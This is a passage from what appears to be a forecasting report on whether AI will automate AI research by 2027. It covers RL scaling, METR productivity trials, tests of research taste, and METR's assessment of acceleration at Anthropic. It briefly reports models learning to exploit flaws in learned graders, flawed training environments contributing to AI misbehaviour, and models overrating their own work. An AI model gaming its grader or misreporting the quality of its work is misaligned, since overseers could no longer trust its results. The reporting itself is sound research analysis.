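The result matters less for long tasks than it seems. Suppose a job has ten steps and a pretrained model gets each one right 5% of the time. It would finish the job about once in ten trillion attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model would finish 35% of the time. The ability to do the whole job would be new for practical purposes, even though the model could already do each step occasionally. Making many attempts also helps only when something can pick out the right answer. A company can run 1,000 attempts at a program and keep the one that passes the tests, but it has no such test for a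 business strategy.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this finding. It argues that RL can extend reasoning beyond the pretrained model when developers use a curriculum, which controls what the model practises at each stage. A model that has mastered one level can sometimes solve problems at the next, which gives RL something to reward. This partly conflicts with Khatri and colleagues' finding that a curriculum mostly affects how fast a model learns, but they measured the average pass rate, and a model can keep the same average while solving a wider range of problems. The open problems that AI solved in autumn 2026 also make a strict limit on what RL can add hard to believe, though the models that solved them probably had better pretraining as well.

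### The one-off gain

RL computation grew extremely fast at first because it started so low. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, which it had released only four months earlier. Total training computation was growing about fourfold a year. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* pointed out that RL's faster growth could not last, because once RL took up a large part of total training computation, it could grow only as fast as the total.

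Suppose RL starts at 1% of pretraining computation and grows tenfold every four months, while pretraining grows fourfold a year.

| Month | Pretraining computation | RL computation | RL as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.10 | 6% |
| 8 | 2.52 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 10 | 3.17 | 3.16 | 100% |

RL compute catches up with pretraining compute after ten months. RL then uses half of all training compute, so even a company that dropped pretraining altogether could only double its RL compute. Growth in RL compute must then slow from 1,000-fold a year to about fourfold. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain in capability, the yearly gain from scaling up RL falls to a fifth of what it was.

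Changing the starting share moves the date when RL catches up by only months. Khatri and colleagues put the share at 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, which would mean RL catches up in about seven months. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 20% for the related model DeepSeek-R1, which would mean three or four months. Even a starting share of 0.1% would mean only 15 months. Counting from R1's release in January 2025, RL would have caught up by spring 2026 in every case.

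Companies don't publish how they divide their computation, but there is good indirect evidence that the fast phase of RL scaling is over. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports an Anthropic co-founder's clarification that this total includes RL. RL for DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million. Tenfold growth every four months from R1's level would have passed 10^26 operations in autumn 2025. By December 2026, a training run on that trend would have cost more than $500 billion at R1's price per operation. Anthropic's largest models may have taken more than 10^26 operations, but not on that scale.

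RL computation has therefore almost certainly stopped growing at its early pace, as the one-off-gain argument predicted. But the argument has so far been a poor guide to capability, which has kept improving without a visible slowdown. METR's November estimate of the doubling time for time horizons was the shortest it had published, and Claude Fable 5.2 was above the earlier ECI trend. Epoch AI had warned that models could keep improving quickly after the growth in computation slowed, because better data or algorithms might have caused most of the early gains.

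### How little a pass or fail teaches

Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning (RL) is a very inefficient way for models to learn. A model can improve by reasoning for longer when someone uses it, or by getting more RL beforehand. Ord compares the two using OpenAI's benchmark results for its reasoning models, and finds that 100 times as much reasoning brings a gain that typically takes 10,000 times as much RL.

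Ord's essay *How well does RL scale* extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that getting the same improvement as one of these steps takes about 1,000 times as much reasoning. That is three factors of ten, and RL needs twice as many, so RL computation would have to grow a millionfold. This would take two years if it grew tenfold every four months, or ten years if it grew fourfold a year.

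Ord acknowledges that the millionfold figure is an educated guess, and it combines estimates from different models and tests. It is unclear what the underlying OpenAI charts count as training computation, though Epoch AI thinks it is almost certainly RL alone. The comparison covers only adding computation to a given kind of RL, so it provides little evidence about how much a better kind could achieve.

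Ord also suggests that returns are poor because RL gives the model much less information than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in RL it may learn only whether the whole attempt succeeded. A pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.08 bits on average when it succeeds once in 100 attempts. Attempts at the hardest tasks can run to a million tokens or more. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* concludes that RL on such tasks yields roughly a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining, and that the gap will grow as tasks get longer.

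This explains why RL needs so much computation, but it doesn't by itself explain why its returns should shrink. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining for the same progress, every tenfold increase in computation would still bring the same gain. Returns shrink only if RL becomes less efficient during training. That may happen because models often write longer answers as RL continues, so the same computation produces fewer results.

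Some bits of information are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns things like spelling and names, while a pass or fail in reinforcement learning is direct evidence of whether an approach works. Developers also have several ways to get more out of each attempt.

**Better environments.** An environment is a set of tasks together with the tools and the checking program. Good ones offer tasks at the right difficulty and can check intermediate steps as well as the result. If a coding task has 20 separate tests, for example, the model can learn which parts of its program work. Epoch AI worried in 2025 that companies might run out of suitable problems. Anthropic now has thousands of environments, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Kaplan's post. But Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some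 recent incidents of AI misbehaviour, so adding environments quickly can also train models to behave badly.

A second model, called a learned grader, can score work that no simple program can check. It can also give partial credit or explain what went wrong, which provides more information than a pass or fail. But the model in training learns to produce whatever the grader rewards, including bad work that the grader scores highly by mistake, and more training gives it more chances to find those mistakes.

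Longer tasks make Ord's ratio worse because the model writes more for each result. Training on them may still be worthwhile, since short exercises give little practice in planning and recovering from mistakes over many hours.

Once RL has produced a model that solves hard problems, developers can use distillation, which means collecting the model's solutions and training another model to predict them token by token. The search has to be done only once, and the next model learns from the solutions as efficiently as in pretraining. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning first learned from the reasoning of an OpenAI model, and then needed RL that used less than 0.01% as much computation as its pretraining. Distillation is a good way to catch up with a stronger model, but at the frontier no stronger model exists, and it works there only if RL keeps producing solutions that the next model could not easily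 have found.

### Work that is hard to check

An Automated Coder (AC) could come almost entirely from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) also need skills for which feedback is slow or unclear.

Reinforcement learning would get far fewer scored attempts from long research projects than it gets from math problems. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model on math for 7,400 steps, which makes about 5.7 million scored attempts at their standard 768 per step. A company that ran 1,000 month-long research projects at once would get 12,000 results in a year, and luck would affect many of them. At that rate, it would need more than 400 years to get as many results as the math run.

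Models may not need direct practice at a task, because skills can transfer. A model that learns from coding to test its assumptions and keep track of a long plan might do the same in a legal case. Khatri and colleagues found that training on one set of mathematics problems also raised scores on a school mathematics competition, but those tasks are closely related, and the result does not show that mathematics helps with management. In 2025, Epoch AI called transfer to fuzzier fields highly uncertain. By late 2026, models had become much stronger but still showed weaknesses in judgement on Epoch AI's own research tasks.

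Research taste is probably easier to train than judgement in most professions. A company can hide the results of thousands of past experiments and train a model to predict which ones worked. It can also let the model choose small experiments and reward it when they improve a measurable result, such as pretraining loss. This would teach the model to pick promising changes to existing systems. It would help less with deciding which question deserves two years of work, because there are few such decisions to learn from and nobody knows what the alternatives would have produced.

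Learned graders could extend RL to more of this work. But to use one safely, a company must be able to tell good work from work that only looks good, which is the same problem that made RL hard to apply to it in the first place.

### What Kaplan's figures imply

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His evidence includes Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP of compute, many of them far less. Outside estimates had usually been too high. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, had guessed about three times that amount for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov also noted that Anthropic said only "most", which leaves room for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

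If Kaplan is right, forecasts that tie capability closely to training computation have misidentified the main cause of capability gains. Automated researchers can improve algorithms without new chips, so Kaplan's claim strengthens the case for a transition near 2027, but less than it may seem to.

First, "algorithmic progress" includes the invention of reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats o1's leap as a major algorithmic innovation because OpenAI achieved it without much more training computation. So part of the progress Kaplan describes may be the same one-off gain from reasoning training. Researchers would have to find more advances of that size to keep up the pace.

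Second, Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The low totals cover only the final training runs, and the research behind those models may still have needed a lot of computation.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that algorithms suited mainly to large training runs are probably only a small obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Davidson guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so growth in scale can't account for much of the measured gain. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

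Low totals also mean that companies have room to increase them. Nesov guesses that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 15 times the 10^26 figure. If so, 2027 could bring a large gain from computation in addition to gains from better algorithms, and RL could start from a better pretrained model.

### Four outcomes for 2027

If gains from RL fade and nothing replaces them, progress might fall to between a half and a third of its recent pace, since reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as others. In Kokotajlo's August estimates, the excess in coding uplift doubles every five months and an AC arrives in May 2028. Doubling every ten months would move that date to early 2030, and doubling every 15 months would move it to late 2031. A transition in 2027 would then be very unlikely. Such a slowdown looks less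 likely than it did in 2025, given the record since RL computation slowed.

If reinforcement learning keeps working but only on tasks whose results can be checked, forecasts for an automated coder (AC) barely change, and one could still arrive in 2027. Later milestones would be delayed, because AI that writes excellent code would still depend on people to choose the research. AI companies could speed up noticeably in 2027 without reaching a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) could be many years away.

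An early date is most likely if gains from reinforcement learning transfer broadly, because research taste would then improve along with coding. The step from AC to SAR could then take months, and a company could reach both in 2027. Forecasts of TED-AI in 2027 rely heavily on transfer of this scale, which no public experiment has shown.

RL might also fade while better pretraining and new algorithms take its place, and OpenAI's recent losses suggest this could happen. The trend would then continue without the method that started it, so an early forecast could remain credible even if Ord is right about RL. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

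## Controlled experiments on speed and judgement

Forecasts of a transition in 2027 assume that AI is already speeding up research and will soon have the judgement to direct it. Experiments can test both assumptions, either by comparing people who have AI with people who don't or by giving people and AI the same task.

### A trial that found a slowdown

The best-known experiment on speed found that AI made people slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 open-source developers. The developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They chose the tasks themselves, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or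 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut task times by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut them by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80 minutes with it but had needed 119, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

That error matters more for forecasting than the slowdown does, because many published figures for uplift are self-reports. In May 2026, for example, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. Their median answers put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4x to 2x, but METR warned that it had reasons to doubt the size of the gain. If the Anthropic engineers who reported 4x exaggerated as much as the developers in the trial, their true uplift was about 2.7x. But the developers had only moderate experience with AI, and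 people who have since used it every day may judge their speed better or worse.

The slowdown itself is weak evidence about programmers in general. Its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so it only just excluded no effect. The developers also knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from AI. Someone new to the same code might have worked faster with the same tools. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards.

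### Why the next trial went wrong

In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools and more people. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 joined, together supplying more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The table shows the results of both trials as uplift, where anything below 1x is a slowdown.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
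|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include the possibility of no effect, but they extend to speedups of 1.6x for the returning developers and 1.18x for the new ones. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the central estimates, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were often missing from the trial.

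Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI. Developers who expected AI to help a great deal had the most to lose from this, and a growing share of developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

Developers who took part could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

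Keeping just a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 9.5 hours each and the other two to two hours each, which saves 20 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 4 of 80 hours, or 5%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. For example, a developer might use three agents at once on three tasks that would each take three hours by hand, and finish them all in four hours. If the developer logged four hours for each task, AI would appear to have made the work take a third longer, even though the developer had done nine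 hours' work in four.

METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence about how much the speedup had grown since early 2025. Its belief that developers had become faster rests largely on conversations with them, and an earlier trial had shown how unreliable such impressions can be. However, when developers turn down $50 an hour to avoid working without AI, that is stronger evidence than an opinion in a survey, because refusing costs them money. It shows that they value AI, though they may do so because it makes work more pleasant as well as faster.

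*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalysed the results to see how much the missing people and tasks might matter. It found speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the type of task and developer, and about 20% overall when it deliberately favoured high values. This suggests that the mix of participants could explain a good part of the small average effect. But a reanalysis can only reweight the tasks that developers submitted, so it cannot recover the 20-hour jobs they kept back. The estimates of 1.04x to 1.2x are therefore better read as low figures for late 2025 than as a measurement of AI's effect now.

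### A fixed task

METR considered two main ways to redesign the trial. One was to have each developer use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would risk having to work without it for the whole trial, and the results would be less precise. The other was to give everyone the same task, so that nobody could pick one that suited the tools.

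METR tried the second approach in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

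No group worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI. The 1.8x also can't be multiplied by the earlier 1.2x to conclude that AI now gives an uplift of about 2.2x, because the two experiments used different people, tasks and starting models. The task was also of the kind at which recent models are strongest, because a computer can easily measure the script's running time.

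A ratio of times can make a small difference in results look large. The first few hours of work on slow code often bring most of the gains. If the Opus 4.6 group improved the script little after its fifth hour, the Fable 5 group could reach the same point much sooner and still finish only slightly ahead.

The pilot shows how quickly trials of this kind go out of date. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Fable 5 was available by August, and switching from the first to the second nearly halved the time people needed. METR's second trial took six months from its start to its first published results. By early December 2026, the tools in it were about a year old, and the length of software task that AI can complete had recently been growing about tenfold a year. A finding about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost no help in estimating how fast someone works with Claude Fable 5.2. The first trial's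 finding about self-reports should last longer, because it concerns people's ability to judge their own speed.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Even a perfect measurement of task speed would not be enough to determine the speed of research, partly because researchers also wait for experiments and computing power. In the earlier example, doubling coding speed raised the overall pace of progress only 1.17-fold. AI also changes which tasks people do, so the speed of research depends on more than how fast they do each one.

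In a note on task substitution from May 2026, METR distinguished uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Old tasks are the work people would have done without AI, and new tasks are what they do once they have it. A made-up working day of ten hours shows how different the three can be:

- AI makes a researcher's usual analysis 1.2 times as fast, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.2x.
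- It makes interactive charts ten times as fast. The researcher rarely made them before, but now spends half the day on them.
- The day's output would have taken 56 hours by hand, six for the analysis and 50 for the charts. The uplift on new tasks is 5.6x.
- The researcher considers the charts worth as much as eight hours of the old, unaided analysis. Together with the six hours' worth of analysis, the day is worth 14 hours instead of ten, an uplift in value of 1.4x.

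All three figures are correct, but only the last is close to what a forecaster needs. A person who says "this would have taken me a week without AI" is describing the second, which can be very large even if the work was barely worth doing. METR's developer trials come closer to measuring the first, although some participants told METR that they had started attempting different kinds of tasks because of AI. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, such as writing more or fewer tests, and comparing completion times doesn't capture that difference.

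These effects can also make a trial understate AI's value to research. If AI makes an experiment practical that nobody would have attempted before, that benefit won't show up in a comparison on old tasks.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would also have to decide what is worth doing, and models have done much worse in experiments on this than in those on coding. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information.

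In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tests of judgement to METR's regular measurements. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. METR nevertheless rated the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These results are compatible if a design can be competent without being one METR would want to run.

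This test is close to real research because METR designs evaluations professionally and its staff can tell which ones are worth having. But the verdict depends on one organisation's opinion of one kind of work, and METR already has many evaluations, so a new one has to improve on those to be useful. The rise from one grade to the next within a year is real progress, but nobody knows how many more such steps separate a borderline design from an excellent one.

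In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had evaluated Opus 5.5 on a similar task in September, using conceptual arguments that people had already rated. Such arguments are a useful test because no program can check them, but they test research taste less directly, since someone can be good at spotting a flaw in an argument about ethics and bad at choosing experiments. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

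METR (2026) found the same contrast between checkable work and research as a whole when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, mainly because Mythos 5.2 did so well at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. It formed that view in September, before seeing most of the internal information behind its later report on Anthropic.

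### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI tested models on work its employees do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described the first round in October. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and they required models to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

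In the November round, Hong reported an average of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also ranked their own work above better work by people, so it would be risky to let them check their own work.

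An average of 82% is consistent with no task being up to standard, because a report that gets most things right but misses its main finding still isn't fit to publish. A few more points could therefore turn many failures into passes at once, the same effect that made abilities seem to emerge suddenly under pass-or-fail scoring. The results also don't measure how much time AI saves. An employee who can correct a draft that is four-fifths right may finish much sooner than one who starts from scratch, or may spend just as long finding the errors.

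Epoch AI is a small research group, and its tasks may not represent work elsewhere. That limitation matters less for the comparison between the two leading models, which roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but were 17 points apart on this work. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ a lot in how useful they are to an employer. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

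### Choosing between research proposals

The most direct test of research taste is to ask which of two projects is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is such a test, built from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each group of proposals, first scoring alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores.

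Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for strongly held preferences. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised the estimated agreement to 77%. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time.

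That is about 55 matches out of 92 pairs, compared with 46 from guessing. The margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, so almost none of the models clearly beat chance. The human figure is uncertain too. Baig and colleagues got 83% when they used a more ordinary measure of agreement, but only 50 of the pairs had the scores needed to calculate it.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE. The number of pairs is too small to rank the models reliably.

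Some of the weakness may be easy to fix. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal stuck to it. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

A more basic limitation is that TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded. A model with better taste than the experts would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. The test also covers only safety research. Many research choices at an AI company are about making models more capable, and an experiment can often settle which of those ideas is better.

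### When AI beat the researchers

In August 2026, the same month as TASTE, Anthropic published an experiment with the opposite result. AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each failure had a benchmark, so the agents could propose a training method, test it and try again. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

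The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The agents' methods also worked on tests the agents had not used, including simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so it is unlikely that the agents had just gamed the benchmarks. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve their results.

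The comparison is slightly uneven because it sets the best methods from repeated automated testing against what people could do in one working day. A team with several weeks might have done much better. But for a company deciding how to do its research, the cost of a result matters more than whether the comparison was fair. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine agents worked for 800 hours in total on a single well-defined problem in training chat models. They reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained with the correct answers. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, which is less than half the hourly rate METR paid the developers in its second trial.

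People chose the problems and built the benchmarks in both experiments, so neither shows that AI can find an important problem or recognise an unfamiliar kind of failure. But the experiments do weaken the argument that poor research taste will hold back automated research everywhere. When the research involves a small model that trains quickly, an agent can try a hundred ideas and keep the best without knowing in advance which are good. If each test takes weeks on thousands of chips, a company can run only a few, and most of the value comes from choosing the right ones.

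## Measurements from inside the AI companies

Trials with outside developers leave out researchers at AI companies, whose speed matters most for an intelligence explosion. These researchers use models that nobody else has and can spend far more on running them. In autumn 2026, internal figures from three of these companies became public. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI has already sped up progress a lot, while OpenAI's and Google's suggest a smaller effect.

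### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of the evidence on Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

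*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave METR the scores of unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. Those dates matter because a model can help with research long before its public release. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it worked from Anthropic's records and interviews.

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The last column below applies METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. At 1.9x, progress exceeds the old pace by 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would therefore raise the pace to about 1.7x, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their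 forecast.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Pace if only AI's share of the acceleration counts |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9x | 1.7x |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5x to 2.8x | 1.4x to 2.4x |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x | 1.1x to 2.5x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x | 1.3x |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Changing that assumption produced estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1x would mean hardly any acceleration.

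METR offers two interpretations of the 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, in which case the main analysis exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case comparing them with those companies' models is misleading and 1.9x could still be right. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later rise look larger than it was.

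The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the newer internal models don't fit the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump after which progress returned to its old pace, though the public models alone could support that view. He adds that including recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7x to 1.9x.

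Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably progressing about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It based this judgement on more than the AECI, and not everyone on the team agreed. METR was uncertain how far the gain extends to messier work.

### Why METR credits AI

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. METR's 80% figure is a subjective estimate for October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration AI caused.

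The interviews show why they might disagree. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right, since a company can hire more researchers while AI makes each of them faster.

So far AI mostly helps people do research. It could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding would be very useful for judging forecasts about 2027, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR considered, so outsiders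 can't tell how much weight it deserves.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and details of forecasts.

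According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential details from helping its rivals progress faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

The public AECI analysis is therefore only part of METR's case, so the whole case could be strong even if that analysis is weak. Outsiders can't check the hidden evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust METR. One reason for doubt is that METR wants future access to AI companies, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could put that at risk. Another is that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. On the other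 hand, people are less likely to misread ambiguous evidence in favour of a conclusion that surprises them. METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

Hidden evidence might not persuade everyone who saw it. METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

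### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Whether the figure is above or below two matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models improve. The policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), under the version that took effect in July, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause.

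In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

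In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. By early November, Anthropic had written in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it.

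Nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97x from 2x. METR's analyses range from 1.1x to 2.9x, so a company in Anthropic's position can choose a defensible analysis that puts it above or below 2x. The policy also compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR used the average over about nineteen months. If Anthropic had one unusually fast stretch in that time, it could now be progressing at twice its average rate and still fall short of its threshold.

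Anthropic's earlier assessments had similar weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey it cited had too few respondents and coarse questions. The argument also overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it, and METR reported such a speedup six months later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, such as internal tests of research ability.

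### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted parts, used three steps to estimate how much faster.

1. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. When they normally supply half of it, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. When they supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
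2. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, as in the simplest Cobb-Douglas function, research speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that researchers need an uplift of about 10x.

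An uplift of 10x here means that each researcher does everything, including thinking, ten times as fast. That is worth far more than ten times as many researchers, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring more people, no matter how many.

The first two steps turn a modest disagreement about the pace of progress into a large disagreement about researchers. The table assumes that algorithms normally account for half of progress, and it omits the third step.

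| Overall speedup due to AI | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Labour speedup if labour and computing power matter equally | Labour speedup if computing power matters twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x | 4.1x |
| 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x | 14x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x | 27x |

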